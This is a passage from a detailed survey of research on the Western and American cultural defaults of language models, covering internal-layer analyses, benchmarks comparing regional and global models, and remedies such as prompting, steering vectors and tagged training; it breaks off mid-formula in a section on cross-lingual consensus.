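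*When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that even the most advanced models it tested often reverted to English in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. It also reports that making them reason in the user's language lowered their accuracy.

### Questions with different answers in Japan and the United States

An English word in a middle layer is harmless if it means the same as the output word, but a middle layer can also contain a different answer, which is more worrying. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, asked Llama 2 in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favored September, when American schools typically start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers.

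The researchers followed this with a larger test in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 49 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as the name of the highest mountain, and asked the models these questions about "our country" in Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. To get reference answers, they first asked each model about the United States in English and about the local country in the local language. They then used the logit lens to track the probability of both answers through the model's layers.

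In all four languages, Llama 2's middle layers first leaned toward the American answer. The two Japanese models, Swallow (Llama 2 with further training on mostly Japanese text) and LLM-jp (trained on roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English), didn't show this lean when the questions were in Japanese. The models for the other three languages behaved similarly in their own languages. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2's final answer was English, while Swallow and LLM-jp answered Japanese. But when the questions about "our country" were in English, both Japanese models also leaned toward American answers.

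The test somewhat exaggerates the American lead because it tracks the American answer in English and the local answer in the local language. If Mount Fuji appeared in Llama 2's middle layers under its English name, it would not count toward the Japanese answer. The Japanese wording is also slightly odd, because it uses *hongoku* for "our country", a word that usually means the home country of someone living abroad. With 49 questions and one country per language, the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is.

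### From English processing to Western content

This evidence does not establish that English-like processing causes Western answers. English is not the same as American culture, since people also write about Javanese breakfasts and Ramadan in English. A model could represent *nasi uduk* internally as "rice" and "coconut milk" and still suggest the right breakfast for someone in Yogyakarta.

In the school example, the model leaned toward the American answer in its middle layers but still gave the local one. With the question about the official language, the same kind of lean came before a wrong answer. The lean may therefore influence the final answer, but it doesn't determine it.

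A common cause could also explain the link. Only about 0.1 percent of Llama 2's training text was Japanese, compared with 90 percent of the text added for Swallow. That extra text probably taught Swallow more about Japan and shifted its internal processing toward Japanese. The two models would then differ in both respects even if the internal language had no effect on the content.

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested the related idea that models do better when their internal language stays the same from layer to layer. The study added long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese to the prompt to disturb the internal language, then measured accuracy on questions such as who the prime minister of Japan is. Less consistency went with lower accuracy when LLM-jp answered Japanese questions, as expected, but with higher accuracy when Gemma 3 answered English ones. Gemma 3 and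 Qwen 2.5 got almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions right, so the test could show little about them in those languages.

If processing in English were the main source of Western content, models should do worst when the whole prompt is in English. That was true of the Asian languages in Camellia, but models adapted better to Arab contexts when prompted in English than in Arabic. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would change a model's internal language while keeping the question and the training the same, then count how many answers became local.

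### The same question with and without a country

The explicit–implicit localization gap is much better evidence that models have local knowledge they don't use. It is the extra accuracy models gain when a question is in English and states the country, compared with when it is in the local language and doesn't. Veselovsky and colleagues measured the gap in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, using questions about names, cities and other cultural facts. Some questions were written by OpenAI's o1-preview and others came from an existing benchmark. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Aya-8b, two sizes of Gemma 2 and three versions of Llama 3.1. Larger models had smaller average gaps.

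| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 35 points (9 billion parameters) | 22 points (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 37 points (8 billion) | 20 points (70 billion) |

The test with a single local word, such as the name of a dish, suggested that poor language skills are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Veselovsky and colleagues also tried stating the country in the local language, which produced local answers most consistently.

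Part of the gap reflects uncertainty about which country the user means, rather than American bias. When no country was given, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities and 32 percent of those about names, which lowered its score without adding any American answers. The models had a similar problem with the United States. Gemma 2 chose the American answer to about 60 percent of English questions when no country was given, and to about 90 percent when the user claimed to live there. If it had already assumed an American user, naming the country would have made little difference.

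To find where in the model the country starts to affect the answer, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of a model into another. Suppose an English prompt asks for a common name and offers (1) George or (2) Sergey, and the model picks George. The researchers run the same question in Russian, with the options labeled A and B, and save the list of numbers for the last token after some layer. Then they run the English prompt again and replace the list for its last token after the same layer with the saved one.

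The label the model chooses shows what the copied numbers contained. B means they carried over the finished Russian answer, while 2 means they carried over something more general that made Sergey the better choice in the English prompt. Copying in Gemma 2's early layers made little difference, because later layers brought the original context back in. In the last layers, copying made the model give the label from the Russian prompt, but between about layers 23 and 30 the model often gave the local answer with the English prompt's label.

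This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 has the local information and that a change in the middle layers can make the model use it. The effect was weaker when the copied numbers came from a translated question than from one that stated the country. Language alone seems to be a weaker cue, although the two experiments also used different target prompts.

Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, describe a similar sequence in which models first process the subject of a question, such as food, then identify the culture it concerns, and then narrow down the answer. For cultures with less coverage, models identified the culture later and confused it more with others. In those cases, the problem may be partly missing knowledge and not just a poor default.

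### Separating local knowledge from language skill

Zhang and colleagues studied about 80 models and 13 local languages in *The Masked Advantage*. They used questions that need no local knowledge to estimate how much the language itself lowers a model's performance, then removed that effect from the results on local questions.

The calculation uses the Rasch model, a standard way to score exams. If θ is a model's ability and b is the difficulty of a question, the probability of a right answer is

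P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Each model gets a separate ability score for each type of question in each language. One extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The table gives invented ability scores for one model, with its accuracy on a question of difficulty 0 in brackets.

| Questions | English | Nepali | Nepali minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local knowledge needed | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) | −1.0 |
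| About Nepal | 0.6 (65%) | 0.4 (60%) | −0.2 |

The first row shows that this model normally scores a full point lower in Nepali than in English. On questions about Nepal, in the second row, it still scores lower in Nepali, but only by 0.2. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference, −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8, as easier access to local knowledge through Nepali.

In the real data, every reported model did better in English on questions that needed no local knowledge, by 0.79 points on average. After subtracting this English advantage, models did better on local questions in the local language in 98 percent of cases. In Chinese and French, the local language had an average advantage on these questions even before the subtraction, by 0.48 and 0.42 points respectively. The strongest commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered most local questions better in the local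 language than in English. These results don't fit well with the idea that models store all their information about a country in English and translate it on demand. The size of the local-language advantage also depends on where a model was built.

The direction of translation could account for part of the result. The questions without local content came from a test written in English and later translated, while the local questions were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes any question slightly harder, English has an advantage on the first set and the local language has one on the second, and subtracting one gap from the other adds the two effects together. For example, if translation lowers scores by 0.2 points, a model that is equally good in both languages would show a false local advantage of 0.4 points.

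Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, which should limit the effect of translation errors. When languages were grouped by how much text exists in them, the average advantage ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 points. Translation could explain the whole advantage only if it lowered the odds of a right answer by roughly 30 to 40 percent. That seems like a lot for checked translations, so a real advantage probably remains. However, the questions were multiple choice and the local ones named the country, so the results show what the models know about a country, not which culture they default to when none is named.

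### An American default inside the model

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureLens, a test that compares what happens inside a model with and without a country in the prompt. The test contains 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, based on an online guide to customs called the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must say what the host should do. According to the guide, people there don't open gifts immediately.

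Arif and colleagues ran three models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on every situation. They recorded the list of numbers in a middle layer just before the answer began, first without the country and then with it. The size of the change was

Shift = ‖h(country named) − h(no country)‖ / ‖h(no country)‖

The double bars denote the length of a list treated as a vector. If a model already defaults to a certain country, naming that country should cause only a small shift. In all three models, the United States had the smallest average shift of the 75 countries. Its shift was a little over half the average for the non-English-speaking countries in Llama and Gemma, and almost three-quarters in Qwen. Canada and the United Kingdom were also among the four countries with the smallest shifts in each model, but New Zealand ranked 31st in Gemma, so the default is closer to the United States than to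 English-speaking countries in general.

The models' advice fits this account. When no country was named, it matched local customs 22 to 26 percentage points more often for the five main English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the country cut the difference to 7 to 9 points. Arif and colleagues also read 45 answers that were wrong for other countries, and 44 of them recommended a specific behavior that conflicted with the local custom. The advice was typically to be direct, punctual and informal about rank, for example by calling a colleague by their first name.

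Countries with larger shifts also tended to gain more from being named, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the internal default would change the advice.

Arif and colleagues did intervene in another experiment, in which the prompt named the country but also stated a false custom. When the prompt wrongly claimed that refusing a second helping is impolite in Sweden, Llama repeated the claim, although it had given the correct custom when told only the country. The researchers blocked the model from using the false sentence while it answered. For situations that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, blocking raised the share of correct answers from 26 to 89 percent, and in Gemma the share rose from 18 to 86 percent. The models still had the correct knowledge, but the false sentence had overridden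 it.

CultureLens also gives a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests such as the one in *The Masked Advantage*. Even when a model picked the right option for a named country, its freely written advice for the same situation matched the local custom only 65 to 81 percent of the time.

All the prompts in CultureLens are in English, and the United States is a fairly sensible guess for the country of someone who writes in English. The results therefore can't show what a model assumes about someone who writes in Arabic or Hindi. The patching experiment suggests that a prompt in another language would move the model's internal state somewhat toward the local culture, but LocQA shows that American answers still appear often in other languages. Repeating the measurement with Arabic prompts would show whether the United States still has the smallest shift or whether a country such as Egypt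 does.

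## Whether models built for a region do better

One obvious way to avoid a model that defaults to American culture is to build one for the people who will use it. Companies and public institutes in India, the Gulf, East Asia and Europe have done so, often promising that their models will understand both the local language and culture. Whether they succeed depends heavily on what researchers test and in which language.

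### Training from scratch or adapting a global model

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and chooses all the text it learns from. This takes a huge amount of text and computing power. The developers of the original Jais trained it this way, though much of the text they chose was English.

The cheaper way to build a regional model is to continue training an existing global model on local text, local instructions or both. AceGPT began as Meta's Llama 2. Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam, began as Mistral 3.1, a French model with 24 billion parameters. The nine-billion-parameter version of Fanar, a Qatari model, began as Google's Gemma 2. The Jais family includes both Jais-2, which its developers trained from scratch, and the Jais-Adapted series, which they adapted from existing models.

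Other developers besides Nanda's also make large claims about culture. Agarwal and colleagues note that Jais is presented as a model built to preserve Arabic culture. Cohere put "culturally aware" in the title of the paper on its small Arabic model. But developers mostly test these models on language tasks such as summarization, which can't show whether the claims are true.

### Six Indian models and six global ones

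Agarwal and colleagues tested the claims for India by comparing six Indian models with GPT-4o and five open global models of similar size. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. Four of them are adaptations of global models in the study, so the researchers could also compare each with the model it was adapted from. Krutrim-2 seems to have been trained from scratch.

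| Test | What the model does | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Answers the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map | 10 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Answers poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ | 94 |
| CulturalBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about customs | 46 on India, 20 on the United States |
| NormAd | Judges whether someone's behavior is acceptable | 29 on India, 42 or 49 on the United States |

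The paper gives two totals for the etiquette questions in NormAd, 78 and 71, because it lists 49 American questions in one place and 42 in another. It lists 29 Indian questions in both places, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the results for Indian etiquette.

No model came close to India on both axes of the values map. With the default prompts, which were in English and didn't mention India, the average American was closer to India than any of the Indian models was. This may be partly because the models' answers are so uniform. A country's position averages the views of people who disagree, while a model that gives the same answer nearly every time can end up far from every country. Uniform answers can't fully explain the result for Sarvam-M, which was closer to the United States than to India under every kind of prompt. Sarvam-M was also farther from India than its parent model, Mistral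 3.1.

### Measuring a tilt toward Indian or American opinion

For the poll questions, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options with the share of people who chose each one. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are two sets of shares and M is their average, the distance is

D(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Similarity is 1 − D. The cultural alignment differential is then

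CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, United States)

A negative CAD means the model is closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion. Indians and Americans disagree more on some questions than on others, so the researchers also divide CAD by the distance between Indian and American opinion. The normalized score runs from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible).

One question asks how much of a danger Iran's government is to the Middle East and world peace.

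| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great danger | 13% | 51% | 48% |
| Moderate danger | 33% | 37% | 48% |
| Small danger | 31% | 9% | 4% |
| No danger | 23% | 3% | Under 1% |

If the last figure is counted as zero, Sarvam-M's similarity on this question is 0.464 to Indian opinion and 0.834 to American opinion, so CAD is −0.370. The distance between the two countries is 0.444, which gives a normalized score of −0.370 / 0.444 = −0.83, close to the most American score possible.

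Its average over all 94 questions was −0.22, a 22 percent tilt toward the United States, slightly larger than Mistral's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly toward American opinion. The other three Indian models scored close to zero, and no model leaned significantly toward India.

A score near zero may not mean that a model balances two sets of views. A model that gave each of the four answers on Iran a 25 percent probability would score about +0.52, a strong Indian tilt, only because Indian opinion is more evenly spread. Airavata and Gajendra did little better than chance on the etiquette questions, so guesswork may explain their neutral scores here too.

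All four adapted models were closer than their parents to Indian opinion as well as American opinion, which the differential doesn't show. Sarvam-M's average similarity to Indian opinion was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for its parent, Mistral. It looks more American overall because its similarity to American opinion rose slightly more, from 0.43 to 0.55. A model can therefore be more American than its parent on this measure without being less Indian, though some of the rise in both similarities may also come from less decided answers.

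Matching public opinion perfectly may not be a good goal for developers. In the poll data, 53 percent of Indians said that military rule would be a good way to govern, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Sarvam-M gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98 percent. This reflects Indian opinion poorly, but many Indians would still prefer it to a model that recommends military rule.

### What changed between parent and adapted model

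The questions about customs test knowledge instead of opinion. Agarwal and colleagues asked them in English and then in Hindi, but kept the formatting instructions in English. The table compares each global model with the Indian model made from it.

| Global → Indian model | Indian customs, in English | Indian customs, in Hindi | American customs, in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.75 |
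| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.31 |

In English, only Aryabhatta improved on its parent, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training doesn't reliably add knowledge of India. Some of these changes are tiny. Sarvam-M's drop from 0.81 to 0.79 amounts to about one of the 46 questions. Agarwal and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, but their test counts 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence. Gajendra's loss of about six questions is stronger evidence of a real decline.

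The Indian models compare better with their parent models in Hindi, where Aryabhatta and Airavata beat theirs by 9 and 12 points on Indian customs. They gained even more on American customs, so the extra training probably improved their reading of Hindi but taught them little about India. Every model in the table still did worse on Indian customs in Hindi than in English.

Hindi also reduced the American tilt in opinion, though Agarwal and colleagues call the average change of 0.06 for the Indian models marginal. With the whole prompt in Hindi, the unnormalized lean toward the United States fell from 0.11 to 0.05 for Sarvam-M, disappeared for Nanda, and didn't change for Krutrim-2. On the values map, Hindi questions moved the Indian models about 18 percent closer to India, but mainly by moving them closer to the United States, which lies in the same direction.

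The largest loss was in etiquette. When an English prompt named India but gave no other help, Mistral classified 61 percent of the Indian scenes correctly and Sarvam-M only 35 percent, about what guessing would produce. In one scene, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral labeled this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M labeled it acceptable.

Sarvam-M seems to have become worse at applying a rule to a situation, wherever the situation takes place. Even when the prompt stated the relevant rule, its accuracy was 14 points below Mistral's on Indian scenes and 11 points below on American ones, so forgetting Indian customs can't explain all of the loss.

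The comparison also has a problem. Developers often adapt a base model, but Agarwal and colleagues used the global company's instruction-tuned version as the parent. They argue that instruction tuning adds no factual knowledge, which is a reasonable defense for the questions about customs but a weaker one for opinions, since instruction data can change those considerably.

### Pizza, Diwali and a barbecue

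The writing study tested whether this matters to people using the models. The 115 Indian participants wrote about their favorite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for a vacation. Some had no help, while others received suggestions as they typed, from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

Without that instruction, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, so "not Indian" doesn't always mean Western. Sarvam-M did better on festivals, typically suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

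With the instruction, every first suggestion was Indian, but the surrounding prose still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". Agarwal and colleagues also measured how similar the assisted essays were to those that Indians wrote alone. Average similarity was slightly higher with the Indian model, Sarvam-M (0.575), than with GPT-4o (0.559).

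Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions and had little text written by Hindi speakers. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining any model on better data.

### Models from China and the United Arab Emirates

Results from other countries look better for regional models. Zhang and colleagues compared how well each model answered questions about a place when asked in the local language and in English. The table shows the difference in points of ability, with positive numbers where the model did better in the local language.

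| Language | Models from the region | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +1.07 (6 models from China) | +0.28 |
| Arabic | +0.82 (2 from the UAE) | −0.12 |
| French | +0.70 (3 from France) | +0.38 |

A difference of 0.82 is large enough to raise a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50 percent in English to 69 percent in Arabic. Most other models did slightly better on questions about the Arab world when Zhang and colleagues asked in English.

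These numbers compare two languages within one model, so they don't measure whether an Emirati model knows more about Arab countries than GPT-5.4 does. A model with poor English would also have a large gap. Subtracting each model's general advantage in one language or the other corrects much of this problem, and the regional models remain ahead, at 1.25 versus 0.65 in Arabic and 1.44 versus 0.74 in Chinese. But the regional figure for Arabic comes from two models, both apparently from the Jais-2 family.

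Zhang and colleagues also tested five adapted models, and all of them answered local questions better in the local language than in English. After the same subtraction, the two Greek models and the Polish one had a larger local-language advantage than the average general model in those languages, while AceGPT-v2 in Arabic and PersianMind in Persian had a slightly smaller one. Zhang and colleagues infer that adaptation added local knowledge in Greek and Polish, but mostly improved language skills in Arabic and Persian. This matches the results for Airavata and Aryabhatta in Hindi.

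### Choosing a reply in an Arabic conversation

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares Arabic and global models. Its test contains 3,471 short conversations about subjects such as weddings, food and parenting in 13 Arab countries. Each conversation exists in Modern Standard Arabic and in the country's dialect, and the model must choose the culturally appropriate reply from three. An OpenAI model drafted the conversations, and native speakers revised them. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the standard Arabic version.

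| Model | Built for Arabic | No country named | Country and region named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 94 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 94 | 95 |
| SILMA 9B | Yes | 78 | 78 |
| Hala 9B | Yes | 78 | 82 |
| Jais-2 8B | Yes | 74 | 77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 67 | 71 |
| Jais-Adapted 7B | Yes | 55 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 46 | 47 |
| ALLaM 7B | Yes | 42 | 51 |
| Fanar 9B | Yes | 39 | 62 |
| Cohere Arabic 7B | Yes | 36 | 38 |
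| Qwen 3 8B | No | 35 | 38 |

Al Kautsar and colleagues say that Arabic models outperform multilingual ones of similar size. The Arabic models averaged 57 percent and the multilingual ones 49 percent when the prompt named no country, and the best Arabic model also beat the best multilingual one. But not every Arabic model did better. Gemma 2, a multilingual model, beat four of the seven, and Cohere's "culturally aware" model scored barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

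SILMA and Fanar are both adapted from Gemma 2, but SILMA scored 11 points above it and Fanar 28 points below, so adapting the same model can help a lot or do harm. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the cultural effects of fine-tuning Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data varied with the language and the model.

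Fanar recovered most of its loss when the prompt named the country and region. Muhammad Dehan, one of the researchers, told reporters that the knowledge is already in the models, which sometimes need only a little guidance, according to Fast Company Middle East's *MBZUAI study finds AI models struggle to generate Arabic dialects*. That fits the results for Fanar and, to a lesser extent, ALLaM, but not those for Cohere's model, which hardly improved.

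A model's score on a cultural test can reveal little about its language skill. ALLaM, a Saudi model, did badly on a test of choosing replies, but it was the best of the small models at translating standard Arabic into dialect, with an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 from GPT-5. SILMA, one of the best at choosing replies, averaged only 1.3 for translation. Someone who wants a text written in Egyptian Arabic might therefore need a different model from someone who wants advice on Egyptian customs.

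### A model for Portugal that changes the default

Most of these tests name the country or make it obvious, so they reveal little about which country a regional model assumes when none is given. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the country out. They had Portuguese students write 327 questions that someone in Portugal might ask in conversation, such as who the first king was. They then compared Gervásio, a model for European Portuguese, with the Llama models it was adapted from. Each model answered the questions once without any added context and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

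| Model | Question only | Told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% |

The larger Gervásio beat Llama by 14 points when the prompts contained only the question, but Llama was slightly ahead once both models were also given the instruction. The extra training therefore seems to have taught Gervásio very few facts about Portugal, but it made the model more likely to answer a question in European Portuguese as if it were about Portugal.

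These results call for caution, partly because several of the researchers also built Gervásio. They preferred questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong, which may have lowered Gemini's score. They also looked for questions that a Brazilian would answer differently, so a wrong answer from Llama may reflect a Brazilian default rather than an American one. The smaller Gervásio answered only five more questions correctly than the model it was built from.

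### Regional models as stand-ins for real people

Yao and colleagues tested models' values by comparing their answers with those of study participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, rather than with national averages from old surveys. The five regional models were LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore. The general models included recent versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They also fine-tuned 22 copies of a smaller Qwen model on data about particular countries, such as survey answers and responses that local people had rated highly.

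Telling a model which culture or kind of person to represent improved the match in all three groups, but a random subset of the participants still represented their community much better than the models did. The models' answers were usually closer to what participants thought their society expected than to the participants' own values. They also tended to match adults under 45 better than older people.

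This standard is demanding, so a model can fail it and still do better than other models. It also doesn't isolate the effect of regional training. Four of the regional models have 20 to 33 billion parameters, while the general Qwen model has 397 billion, so any ranking of the two groups would partly reflect model size.

### Why the results differ

The language of the test explains more of the disagreement between these studies than the idea that regional models gain local knowledge but not local values. Zhang and colleagues credit a regional model for doing better in its own language than in English, while the main Indian results come from English prompts, where training on Hindi is least likely to help. The knowledge-versus-values explanation fits the Chinese and Emirati results, which concern knowledge, and the worst Indian results, which concern opinions and etiquette. But the Indian models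 also failed to gain knowledge of customs when Agarwal and colleagues asked in English. Results from English prompts still matter in India, where millions of people use English every day.

Values may be harder to change because developers rarely try to change them directly. One exception is DeepSeek, which removed text expressing specifically American views from the training data of DeepSeek-V2. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), a study of how well language models detect stereotypes about particular cultures, DeepSeek-V2 then scored lower on tests of agreement with American views. This result is consistent with the filter having worked, but it doesn't show that the model moved closer to Chinese opinion.

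Some evidence favors training from scratch. Jais-2 had a much larger local advantage in Arabic than the adapted AceGPT-v2, and it beat Jais-Adapted by 19 points in the dialogues. But Jais-2 is also newer than Jais-Adapted, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Training from scratch is also not enough by itself. Krutrim-2 still leaned toward American opinion, and the Arabic-only models in CAMeL still gave Western entities high probabilities. SILMA did slightly better than Jais-2 even though it was adapted from an American model. The training data probably matters more than the starting point. *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions originally written in each language, draws a similar conclusion from a small test of French models and recommends more local writing and less translated text.

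Model size matters most for knowledge. GPT-4o answered 85 percent of the English questions about Indian customs correctly, more than any Indian model, and GPT-5 did far better than every small Arabic model in the dialogues. Zhang and colleagues also found that, within a model family, larger models tended to do better on local questions in the local language, relative to English. A small regional model may therefore do worse than a large global one even if its regional training helped.

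A model that knows more about a country won't necessarily assume that country without being told to, though. When told to assume Portugal, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gervásio model by 17 points. Given only the question, as in most real conversations, it trailed Gervásio by 4 points.

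## Prompts, native data and other attempts to correct the bias

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more than twice as many of the Portuguese students' questions correctly when the prompt included an instruction to assume Portugal. This is the easiest remedy for a Western default, since anyone can add a sentence to a prompt. Developers can also change a model's internal state as it generates text, train it further, or pretrain a new model on different text, with each option requiring more resources than the last.

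### Naming the culture in the prompt

Naous and colleagues tried two additions to CAMeL's culturally grounded prompts. The first, a label reading "[Arab]" in Arabic before the sentence, had little effect on the Cultural Bias Score. Many of the prompts already contained the word "Arab", so the label mostly repeated a cue that the models were not using.

The second addition was a few randomly chosen Arab entities as examples, which lowered the score of most models. The researchers never included the entity being scored among the examples, so the models weren't repeating a word from the prompt. They may still have been continuing a list, since putting "kabsa, mansaf" in the prompt makes a model assign a higher probability to other Arab dishes. The method also requires someone to know beforehand what kind of answer the model will give and which culture it should reflect.

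Stating the user's country is simpler and can work very well. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to choose between two cities without naming a country, it picked the local one 43 percent of the time, slightly below chance. When they named the country, it picked the local city every time.

To look for side effects, they had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without the country stated. They turned each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 and from 0.301 to 0.332 for the smaller Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's rise, from 0.317 to 0.324, is within the margin of error.

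Some loss of variety is harmless, because stories set in Turkey should have more in common than stories that could be set anywhere. More worryingly, a language model that compared the stories rated those with a named country as more stereotypical, although nobody from the countries concerned judged them. The tourist-brochure prose that Sarvam-M wrote for users identified as Indian also suggests stereotyping.

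### Steering the model's internal state

Steering aims to get the benefit of naming a country without putting it in the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on pairs of prompts that differed only in a statement such as "I live in Turkey". At a chosen layer, they averaged the lists of numbers for the last token in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average(h with the country) − average(h without it)

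The result, v, is a steering vector. While the model answers a new prompt, the researchers add a multiple of it to the model's state at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of v is added to the state. If the averages were (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, v would be the difference, (2, −1). With α = 1, adding v would change a state of (0, 4) to (2, 3).

The table shows how often Gemma 2 gave the local answer. The steering vectors in this comparison came from prompts in the local languages.

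| Questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Personal names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by o1-preview | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering improved results on cities about two-thirds as much as naming the country did, but only about a sixth as much on CulturalBench. It worked best where the model only had to choose between an American and a local name or city, which is easier than answering a question about customs.

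A vector calculated only from questions about personal names raised the score on questions about cities from 43 to 67 percent, and vectors calculated from English prompts also worked in other languages. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it made the answers more American.

Veselovsky and colleagues also built a "universal" vector for each language by averaging the vectors for all the other cultures. In Turkish, it raised the share of local answers from 56 to 68 percent, almost as much as the vector for Turkey itself (70 percent). One of the two options was always American, but the universal vector also helped when the United States was the right answer, raising that score from 60 to 66 percent, and on questions with options from several cultures. This suggests that it does more than steer the model away from American answers.

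A universal vector would let a chatbot adapt without knowing the user's country. It would use language as a stand-in for country, which works poorly for people who live abroad.

Steered stories were also more varied than stories with a named country. In Turkish, the average similarity was 0.396 with no country, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country named. The judging model also rated the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues think this is because they add the vector at a single late layer and only to newly generated tokens, whereas an extra sentence in the prompt affects all the processing. But steering requires changing a model's internal numbers, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't do.

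### Training with cultural tags

Further training changes the model permanently, so the user doesn't have to do anything. *The Culture Funnel* tested two ways of using its labels for instruction data. It used 3.1 million examples, produced by translating 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, and versions of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters.

The first method was to train the finished assistant further on only the 15 percent of examples labeled as cultural. The second was to train the base model on all the examples, with the labels added as tags both after each prompt and before each response. This way the model could learn to write down the place a question concerned before answering it. The researchers left the prompt tags out of half the examples.

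| Test | Finished assistant | After cultural examples only | Base model trained without tags | Base model trained with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday local knowledge) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global MMLU-Lite (general knowledge) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

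Training on the cultural examples alone brought almost no improvement and lowered the mathematics score by five points. That isn't very surprising, because the examples were translated from English.

Tags raised the etiquette score by eight points without lowering the mathematics score, but the local knowledge score fell by one point. A tag that marks a question as being about Indonesia can help a model use facts it has already learned about the country, but it doesn't add new ones. The researchers didn't test the cultural tags separately from those for subject, task and language, so the other tags could have produced some or all of the etiquette gain.

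### Learning from agreement between languages

Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, had Llama 3.1 8B produce its own training data. The model wrote questions about particular cultures, and Google Translate put each one into the local language. The model then answered every question several times in both languages. For each language, the researchers measured how well the N answers agreed:

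C = (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)

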